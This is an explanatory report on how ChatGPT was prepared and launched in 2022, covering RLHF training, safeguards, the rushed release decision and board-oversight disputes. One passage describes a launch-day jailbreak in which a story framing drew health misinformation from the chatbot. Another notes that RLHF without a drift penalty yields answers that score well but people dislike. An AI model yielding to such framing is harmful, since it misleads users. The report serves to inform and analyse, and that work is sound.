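# Safety preparation and trust-and-safety capacity behind ChatGPT's launch

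## What OpenAI released on 30 November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco with a staff of around 300, released it on the web on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. It called the release a "research preview", its label for an early public version meant to gather feedback. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) asked users to report bad answers and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports. In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, Kahn (2023) reported that within a day people were using the chatbot to fix computer code, write recipes, ask medical questions and do their homework.

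ChatGPT was unlike anything the public had seen, but the technology was not new. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that staff saw it as a preview of a more polished version of two-year-old technology.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Developers feed it vast quantities of human writing and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and repeating. Nothing in that procedure checks whether the resulting sentence is true. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of such systems, described them to Kahn as "autocomplete on steroids".

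OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Users could give it a task without retraining it by typing a prompt, which contained a plain-text instruction and perhaps a few worked examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly when given only an instruction, and 71.2% when the prompt also included sample questions with their answers.

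But GPT-3 was awkward to use, because it continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what a random web page would contain. Small changes in wording could also make it fail. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the basic GPT-3 model stopped giving usable answers on most of the test sets used when the word "Answer" was deleted from the end of the prompts.

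OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. InstructGPT answered the Moon question by saying that people went there, took pictures and sent them back. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that their paid raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. On tasks that required keeping to a supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It became the default for OpenAI's paying developers on 27 January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

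InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 did, including harmful ones, and it produced far more toxic text when told to. Ouyang and colleagues had allowed the model to comply with requests for harmful or dishonest output, and they left training it to refuse for later work. In January 2022 OpenAI called reliable refusal "an important open research problem". Ten months later it released ChatGPT to the general public, relying in good part on refusals to keep it safe.

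ChatGPT belongs to the GPT-3.5 family of models, which came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI trained the family's base model on computer code as well as ordinary prose. Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's documentation to trace two instruction-following models, text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, to that base model. OpenAI trained the first to imitate good answers and used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the second. It released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2022). OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen body of material) a GPT-3.5 model that had finished its main training in early 2022. It used the same method as for InstructGPT, with conversations added to the training material, and called ChatGPT and InstructGPT "siblings".

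To show how ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT, OpenAI asked both about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote, as if the visit had happened, that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that Columbus died in 1506, then described an imaginary visit.

ChatGPT was a small advance in raw ability. In a set of university lecture slides, *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning*, Schmidt (2023) judged that text-davinci-002, available to developers since early 2022, had "basically same functionality" as ChatGPT without being a chat product. Ye and colleagues likewise found that, across 21 datasets, text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. They concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like but added little to performance. The tasks tested reading and classification, so the results don't show how well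 either model refused dangerous requests. But they fit the view that the largest change on 30 November was in who could access the technology, and how.

### Selling to developers and opening a page to everyone

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered its language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. If members of the public used the models at all, they did so through another company's product, such as a study aid. This gave OpenAI a known customer to vet, and that customer had its own reasons to keep the product under control.

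OpenAI used both advantages. When it opened the API in June 2020, it admitted only approved customers, and every application had to pass a review before going live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI (2020) said developers could make a product safer by keeping a human in the loop, restricting who could use it, capping the length of inputs and outputs, or confining it to certain topics. It also warned that open-ended applications were "especially susceptible to misuse". These applications let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, much as a general chat page does.

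OpenAI loosened its controls on API access before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were already using the API, it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries but kept reviewing apps before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). Developers could also type directly to a model on a test page called the Playground, so they could converse with one well before November 2022.

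OpenAI's lessons from that earlier use came from an unusual group of people. For most of the InstructGPT project, API users came off a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards the company's networks. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts in one of their main datasets, while various writing tasks made up 45.6%.

ChatGPT let people use OpenAI's model directly, without a product built by an outside developer. OpenAI therefore had no developer's application to review, no stated purpose to hold a customer to, and no outside developer setting topic limits. As the product's maker, OpenAI took on alone the duties it had previously shared with its customers.

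After giving ChatGPT to some beta testers, OpenAI opened it to the whole public on one day. Earlier the same year, the company had released its image generator, DALL·E 2, in stages. It began with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March 2022, admitted 1,000 people a week from April and moved to a paid beta in June. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the generator had more than 1.5 million users by September, when the waiting list ended.

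### The safeguards at launch

Four layers stood between a ChatGPT user and a harmful answer.

- **Model training.** OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline inappropriate requests. A VentureBeat reporter who asked it about antisemitic jokes on launch day came away reassured that some guardrails existed.
- **The moderation filter.** This is a separate program that scores text for categories such as hate or self-harm and triggers a warning or a block. OpenAI expected it to let some harmful text through and to flag some harmless text.
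- **Usage policies.** These are OpenAI's written rules on what people may do with its models. The API version that OpenAI published in November 2021 banned nine kinds of content, among them hate, self-harm, political campaigning, spam and malware.
- **Human enforcement.** A written rule stops nobody until someone notices a breach and acts on it. That work belongs to trust and safety, the staff and tools that write a service's rules, detect abuse and act against abusive accounts. Finding an account that churns out advertising spam and closing it is a typical task. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn that spam had been the most common malicious use of GPT-3.

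In its launch post, OpenAI discussed the training and the filter, including their faults, but did not mention enforcement staff. The omission matters because staff who investigate accounts cannot cover a million conversations as readily as a thousand, whereas training and filtering can because they are automatic.

Red-teaming means testing a system before release by trying to make it misbehave, in order to find its faults. A tester might pose as a teenager who wants a dangerous diet and record the model's response.

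A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, often by framing the request as a story or role-play. On launch day, VentureBeat reported an early example in which a user obtained dangerous health misinformation by asking for a story written in a nonfiction style.

Fabrication, which researchers also call hallucination, is a fluent and confident answer that is false or cites things that do not exist. For example, when Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain out of its altered state. Unlike a jailbreak, which requires a user who is trying to get round the rules, fabrication can mislead someone who asks an honest question. A filter that looks for hate or self-harm will not catch a false statement about history, so ChatGPT's main protection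 against fabrication was its training. OpenAI conceded at launch that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

### Users and dates

More than a million people had tried ChatGPT within five days of its release. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced that figure to a single tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it but noted that Altman had a product to promote.

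The other famous number, 100 million monthly users after two months, is an outside estimate. The investment bank UBS made it for January 2023 using data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, according to Hu's Reuters report, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS estimated 57 million for the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT user base has grown faster than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

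Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, quoted a news report with a lower figure of more than 30 million users after two months, which came from two people with knowledge of the numbers. He trusted that figure more because Similarweb infers traffic partly from browser extensions. The popular claim that ChatGPT set an all-time growth record also looks wrong, since Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had spread faster. The dispute matters little for judging OpenAI's preparations, because even 30 million people is hundreds of times the number of developers who had signed up for the API by late 2021, although those developers' products had users of their own.

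The main dates run from the release of InstructGPT to the end of an Italian court case over ChatGPT:

- **27 January 2022:** OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default model on its API.
- **Early 2022:** A GPT-3.5 model finishes training, and a team starts building what becomes ChatGPT.
- **28 November 2022:** OpenAI releases text-davinci-003 to developers.
- **30 November 2022:** ChatGPT opens to the public.
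- **2 February 2023:** OpenAI announces a $20 monthly subscription, at first for users in the United States.
- **20 March 2023:** ChatGPT suffers a data exposure. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, later accuses OpenAI of failing to notify it, one of several charges set out in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026).
- **30 March 2023:** The Garante's investigation begins, by the chronology in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The authority temporarily bans ChatGPT in Italy.
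- **4 January 2024:** The date set in OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* for withdrawing the original GPT-3 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from the API.
- **2 November 2024:** The Garante adopts a decision fining OpenAI €15 million. The fine reaches the press on 20 December, in reports such as Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024).
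- **21 March 2025:** The Court of Rome suspends the decision, as noted in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).
- **18 March 2026:** The court annuls the decision and the fine with it. It rules on jurisdiction alone and does not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

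## The decision to launch and who was told

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 and had begun to show it privately. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said in a deposition that the board saw a demonstration that summer. Heath (2026) published her answer in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, along with part of a draft book co-written by Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. In the draft, Altman demonstrates a chatbot running on GPT-4 at a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022.

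OpenAI's leaders therefore had a chatbot in mind well before November. They expected it to run on the stronger model and to come out later.

### Two weeks to launch

Karen Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, gives the fullest account of the change of plan in *Empire of AI* (2025). She reports that OpenAI's executives heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by seven former OpenAI leaders, and decided to release a chat version of GPT-3.5 in two weeks instead of waiting for GPT-4.

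Hao's book draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI staff, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Her account of the launch decision relies on people she does not name, but other reporting supports much of it. Kevin Roose wrote in The New York Times in February 2023 that staff received the order in mid-November and that ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. Hao and Charlie Warzel gave a similar account in The Atlantic in November 2023, citing three people who had been at the company.

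The two-week schedule thus has support from two sets of reporters. There is less evidence for the Anthropic rumour, which comes mainly from Hao. Roose wrote more generally that executives feared rivals would upstage them. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Briefly's essay for ChatGPT's third anniversary, also says Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market, but does not name the competitor.

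The rumour was at least partly true, since Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude opened to customers in March 2023. If Anthropic's account is right, OpenAI hurried to beat a launch that its rival was holding back. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the two companies' rivalry.

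Court documents add some indirect support. Heath published text messages from 2022 in which OpenAI's leaders worried about Stability AI, which made its models freely available. Murati wrote that it was "not in line at all" with her motivations to rush something out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" because Stability was about to open-source a similar model. She was writing about open-source releases, so the messages do not confirm the story of ChatGPT's launch, but they show that OpenAI's leaders were discussing that year whether to hurry a release because of something they had heard about a competitor.

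Pressure to earn revenue is a poor explanation for the launch, because ChatGPT was free. Lawyers for Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later sued it, alleged in a filing that the company began negotiating a new $10 billion investment from Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue first. But according to the same filing, Nadella pressed for a paid version of ChatGPT only after it had become a hit.

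Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Kahn a less dramatic account. He said early testers had not known what to do with the chatbot, and OpenAI had then tried to build expert bots for particular professions but lacked the right data. It released the general chatbot almost as a last resort. Brockman's and Hao's accounts can both be true, since his explains why OpenAI had an unused chatbot available and hers explains why it came out in November.

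The people who built ChatGPT told Heaven that beta testers had used earlier versions for months. OpenAI had spent much of the year improving the chatbot's answers, but the two-week schedule covered only the time from the decision to launch until the launch itself. This left about two weeks to prepare for a public release on a known date. Some preparation depends on knowing the date and the audience, such as buying server capacity, arranging for someone to read abuse reports and telling the people who should know about the launch.

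Microsoft seems to have had a few weeks' notice before OpenAI began testing ChatGPT in public, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report cited by Business Standard. That fits awkwardly with a decision made thirteen days before launch. Either OpenAI told Microsoft almost immediately, or its executives were already discussing a public release with their investor before they gave staff the order.

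### A "low-key research preview"

Inside OpenAI, leaders called the release a "low-key research preview". They told staff not to frame it as a product launch, according to Briefly's essay. OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and some tweets, held no press event, and did not claim that the chatbot was finished. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers who built it, told Heaven that the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance.

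Calling ChatGPT a "research preview" also lowered the standard it had to meet. OpenAI only had to learn something from it, whereas a company selling a finished product has to be able to say that it works. False or offensive answers could teach OpenAI as much as good ones. Some employees were nervous that the company was rushing out something unfinished, but the label allowed it to list the model's known faults in the launch post and release it anyway.

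Other employees thought GPT-3.5 had already been tested enough that there was little to worry about. OpenAI also had a research reason to launch. Hao and Warzel reported that Altman and other executives expected to learn from ChatGPT's users how people would treat a chatbot, and to apply the lessons to GPT-4.

OpenAI had given people access to DALL·E 2 in stages, so the number exposed to its faults stayed small while the company learned about them. It set no such limit on ChatGPT. By calling ChatGPT a "research preview", OpenAI honestly warned users to expect mistakes, but the label did not limit how many people would encounter those mistakes or what they would use the answers for.

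The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke among the staff, who printed it on laptop stickers, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quoted. Altman used it again in May 2025, when he announced "another low-key research preview" and promised a better name this time "in case it takes off" (Willison, 2025).

### What OpenAI expected

Some staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a single unnamed employee in the passage Willison quoted. Hao's book gives 100,000 as the number of users OpenAI prepared its servers to handle. Both accounts may be correct, since a cautious engineer might well plan for the highest guess, or a single figure may have been reported as two different things. ChatGPT passed one million users in five days.

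The highest bet, 100,000 users, looks low beside DALL·E 2, which had more than 1.5 million users by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch. But the bet was reasonable given OpenAI's existing business, since it was of roughly the same order as the number of developers already using the API. There were also reasons to discount the comparison with DALL·E 2, which made pictures that spread easily on social media and had taken months to reach that size. Earlier chatbots had mostly disappointed people, and OpenAI's own testers had been lukewarm. Still, the company had evidence that an audience of a million was possible, and it seems to have made no plans for one.

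On OpenAI's podcast in July 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until OpenAI decided late one night to shorten the name. Roose had reported the same working title two years earlier. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the same podcast that the company was still debating the night before the launch whether to go ahead. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and thought only about half of the answers were acceptable.

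According to Chen, a senior scientist was trying the model by hand a few hours before release and questioned whether it was good enough to interest anyone. Chen said the argument that night was about whether the public would respond, and he did not mention abuse. OpenAI had done other testing by then, so the story does not describe all of its preparation. But it suggests that the leaders thought the launch was more likely to fail from lack of interest than from abuse.

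Turley said that on the first day the team wondered whether the dashboard that counted users was broken. On the second they attributed the traffic to users in Japan, and on the third they thought the craze would die away. They accepted that it would last only on the fourth day. He said OpenAI ran short of graphics processors and database connections, and some suppliers limited its use of their services, because nothing had been set up to run a product. The team put up a page that apologised for the outages with a poem written by GPT-3.

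These recollections come from a company podcast about a great success, recorded nearly three years later, and the speakers had some reason to exaggerate their surprise. But their accounts match the betting pool, the server figure and what ChatGPT's makers had told Heaven in early 2023, so OpenAI almost certainly prepared for a small audience.

The Atlantic also reported, citing anonymous sources, that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. This does not mean that OpenAI released it without any safety staff, and Agarwal, who worked on policy, spoke to Heaven as one of those involved. But if the report is right, OpenAI left some of the safety staff it would soon need out of the preparations, perhaps because the launch seemed too small to concern them.

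### What the board knew

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The directors' duty was to put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity before investors' profits. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that for this arrangement to work, the company's leaders had to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

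Most of the evidence on what the board knew about ChatGPT comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk accused them of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. Witnesses at the trial testified under oath, unlike the anonymous sources for the rumour and the betting pool.

On 6 May the jury watched a video of Toner's deposition. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that she said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gave the same account. Toner had also told the story in 2024, when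 she was not under oath, in a podcast interview covered in Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

Business Insider reported the same testimony differently. In its version, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts could be true, and in both, Altman had not told Toner. There may also be some confusion with another event, since Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal has described an employee stopping a director in a hallway to ask about a test of GPT-4 in India.

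Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified in person on the same day. She said that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) dated the concern to when OpenAI was preparing the release, but it must have come afterwards if the directors were complaining that nobody had told them.

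In McCauley's deposition, which Heath quoted, a lawyer asked whether the incidents that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 included his "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release". She answered yes. Her trial testimony covered the same complaint, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and lost their board seats when he returned. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner and McCauley had no such tie to Musk, and Toner had given her account publicly two years before the trial.

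Altman's reported answers did not address ChatGPT specifically. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*) and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He was answering a charge of dishonesty. His denial is compatible with the directors' complaint, because a chief executive can fail to mention a launch without meaning to deceive anyone.

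OpenAI's outside directors very likely had no advance notice. It is less accurate to say that "the board" did not know, because three of its nine directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were also executives and knew about the launch. Sutskever had tested the model the night before, if Chen's memory is right. He too could have told the outside directors about ChatGPT in November 2022 and apparently did not, so the failure was not Altman's alone. A year later, Sutskever helped to remove Altman over what he called a "consistent pattern of lying".

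### The joint safety board

OpenAI had a formal process for reviewing releases in late 2022. It and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from the board of directors. Microsoft described the safety board in a statement of its safety policies for the British government. The two companies set up the safety board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or before its use in another product. The review included assessing what the model could do.

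Microsoft said that "several frontier models, including GPT-4" had gone through this process. Neither company appears to have said whether ChatGPT was one of them.

Because of its design, the process might not have covered ChatGPT. Its threshold was based on capability, and ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than models that developers could already use. The launch widened the audience, but more users alone would not put a model over such a threshold. However, the rules also covered later uses of a model, and a public chatbot built on GPT-3.5 could have counted as one. That would have depended on how the two companies read their own rules.

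Microsoft was testing a chatbot called Sydney (or "Sidney") with the public in India in November 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. This seems to be the test that The New Yorker investigated in 2026. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing in India without users' knowledge and had bypassed the joint safety board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

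McCauley confirmed part of this under oath, agreeing that Altman had failed to disclose the release of a GPT-4 test in India without the joint board's review. If The New Yorker is right, Microsoft decided to skip the review, and the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it. So in the month ChatGPT launched, Microsoft was already running a chatbot on a stronger model without the review that both companies had agreed to.

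McCauley's deposition named two further incidents involving the safety board:

- **Three additions to GPT-4.** Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved all three. Hagey reported that this happened in the winter of 2022 and that Toner, when she asked for the documents, found approval for only one.
- **GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023.** Altman said that OpenAI's lawyers had told him it did not need the safety board's review. McCauley said that the directors had seen screenshots to that effect. Murati, in her own deposition, said that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

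So the safety board's existence is weak evidence that ChatGPT's launch was reviewed, though this doesn't prove that ChatGPT missed a review it should have had. A review in 2022 also might not have been thorough. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

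### Did a new interface need the board's attention?

There is a reasonable defence of Altman's silence. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, has pointed out that GPT-3.5 models had been available to developers since March 2022. ChatGPT added a chat page to a model from the same family. The outside directors had already seen GPT-4, so a weaker model would have taught them little about where the technology was going. Staff expected 100,000 users at most. Directors do not normally hear about every new page on a company's website, and those who do may end up managing the company instead of overseeing it.

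The defence is convincing against any suggestion that Altman hid a technical breakthrough, but less so about the launch itself, which changed more than the interface. On 30 November OpenAI let the public use its models directly rather than through outside developers' products. The company had planned to introduce a chatbot with GPT-4, but executives released one earlier on an older model, reportedly because of a competitor.

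OpenAI's nonprofit board existed partly to resist commercial pressure, so it had an obvious interest in knowing that the company had chosen the date of a public release because of rumours about a rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter had warned of AI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". That warning concerned the late stages of building human-level AI, and few people would have placed GPT-3.5 at that stage.

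The low forecast does not settle the matter either, because it came from inside the company and the recent experience with DALL·E 2 pointed to a larger number. Outside directors are useful partly because they can question a forecast that everyone at the company shares. They might have asked what would happen if a million people used the chatbot, who would watch for abuse, and whether the joint safety board had looked at it. They might equally have asked nothing and supported the launch. Six of the nine directors came from outside the company's management, so they had the votes to delay the launch, but there is no sign that they would have wanted to.

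David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers and do not run it, which supports the view that they need not approve each launch. He also said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give them complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was judging facts that they had asked him to assume. His example of a missed safety review was GPT-4 Turbo, not ChatGPT. His distinction between overseeing and running a nonprofit is still useful here, because OpenAI could have told the directors about ChatGPT's launch in one email without giving them the say in running the company that asking their permission would have given them.

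If The Wall Street Journal's report is correct, OpenAI told Microsoft, its main investor, about the launch weeks ahead. It had a practical reason to do so, since Microsoft supplied the computers that would run ChatGPT and was beginning to build OpenAI's models into Bing. But the advance notice makes it hard to argue that the launch was too minor to mention to the directors, whose job was to put the mission before investors.

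## Training the model to refuse

OpenAI's staff felt able to release ChatGPT partly because they believed its training had taught it to refuse bad requests. Agarwal told Heaven that the model had "automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences. She was referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT.

OpenAI gave no formulas or dataset sizes in its launch post. The best guide to the details is the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, released in March 2022, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT.

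### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI started with a GPT-3.5 model that could already write fluent text, and trained it further in five steps:

1. People whom OpenAI called AI trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could draw on suggestions written by a model.
2. OpenAI fine-tuned the GPT-3.5 model to imitate these conversations. It mixed in the InstructGPT training examples, which it had converted into dialogue.
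3. Trainers chatted with the chatbot. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them from best to worst.
4. OpenAI fitted a second model, the reward model, to those rankings. A reward model takes in a prompt and a possible answer and produces a single number, which should be higher for answers that trainers would prefer.
5. OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. It used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes a model in small steps.

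OpenAI repeated the process several times. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, also co-wrote the paper that introduced PPO, according to Patel in the podcast interview *John Schulman*.

OpenAI trained the reward model because human judgement is slow and expensive. For InstructGPT, it collected example answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers to about 33,000. During the last step, the model wrote 256,000 practice answers, and the reward model scored them all so that no one had to read them. The final training run took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

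### Turning rankings into a score

An InstructGPT labeller ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, the ranking shows which answer the labeller preferred. OpenAI adjusted the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average across all the rankings:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

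- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer in the pair.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here it gives the estimated probability that a labeller would prefer $y_w$.
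- $\sum$ means adding up the results for every pair in the ranking.
- $N$ is the number of pairs in the ranking. Dividing by it stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the labeller prefers a refusal over an answer that gives instructions. At first the reward model scores the refusal at 0.5 and the instructions at 1.5. The difference is −1, so the estimated probability that the labeller prefers the refusal is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, and the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. Training then changes the parameters until the scores are reversed. The difference is now +1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the difference grew to 3, the loss would be 0.05.

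The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both would leave it unchanged, so no particular score marks an answer as forbidden.

In the last step OpenAI trained the language model to earn a high reward, but subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model it had started with:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

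- $R(x,y)$ is the reward that the training tries to raise.
- $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model now in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer from the starting model, which had only imitated human examples. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used 0.02.

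If training makes an answer 100 times as likely as it was in the starting model, the penalty is 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 points. OpenAI needed the penalty because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Without it, training can produce odd answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and found that human ratings were poor both with no penalty and with one 100 times stronger than the one they chose.

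When training InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-word training, because training on human feedback had made the model worse at some reading and translation tests. The researchers warned that this could bring back unwanted behaviour if the original training text contained it. OpenAI did not say whether it did the same for ChatGPT.

### The people who ranked the answers

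OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

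Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. More than 96% of the training material was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that such a small group could not represent everyone the models would affect.

Even these screened contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and to save money, OpenAI usually had just one person rank each set of answers. The reward model predicted their preferences with 72% accuracy, and with 70% accuracy for contractors whose rankings it had not learned from. That is respectable for matters of taste, since contractors agreed with each other about as often, but an error rate of more than a quarter would be alarming when judging whether an answer is dangerous.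 The paper does not give a separate accuracy for dangerous requests.

### What the InstructGPT paper measured

InstructGPT's clearest gain was in usefulness. Labellers preferred it to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of contractors who had not produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

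The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required it to use only a supplied text. The researchers also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat myths, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. According to an automatic grader, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69%. Human graders found a "small but significant" improvement, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

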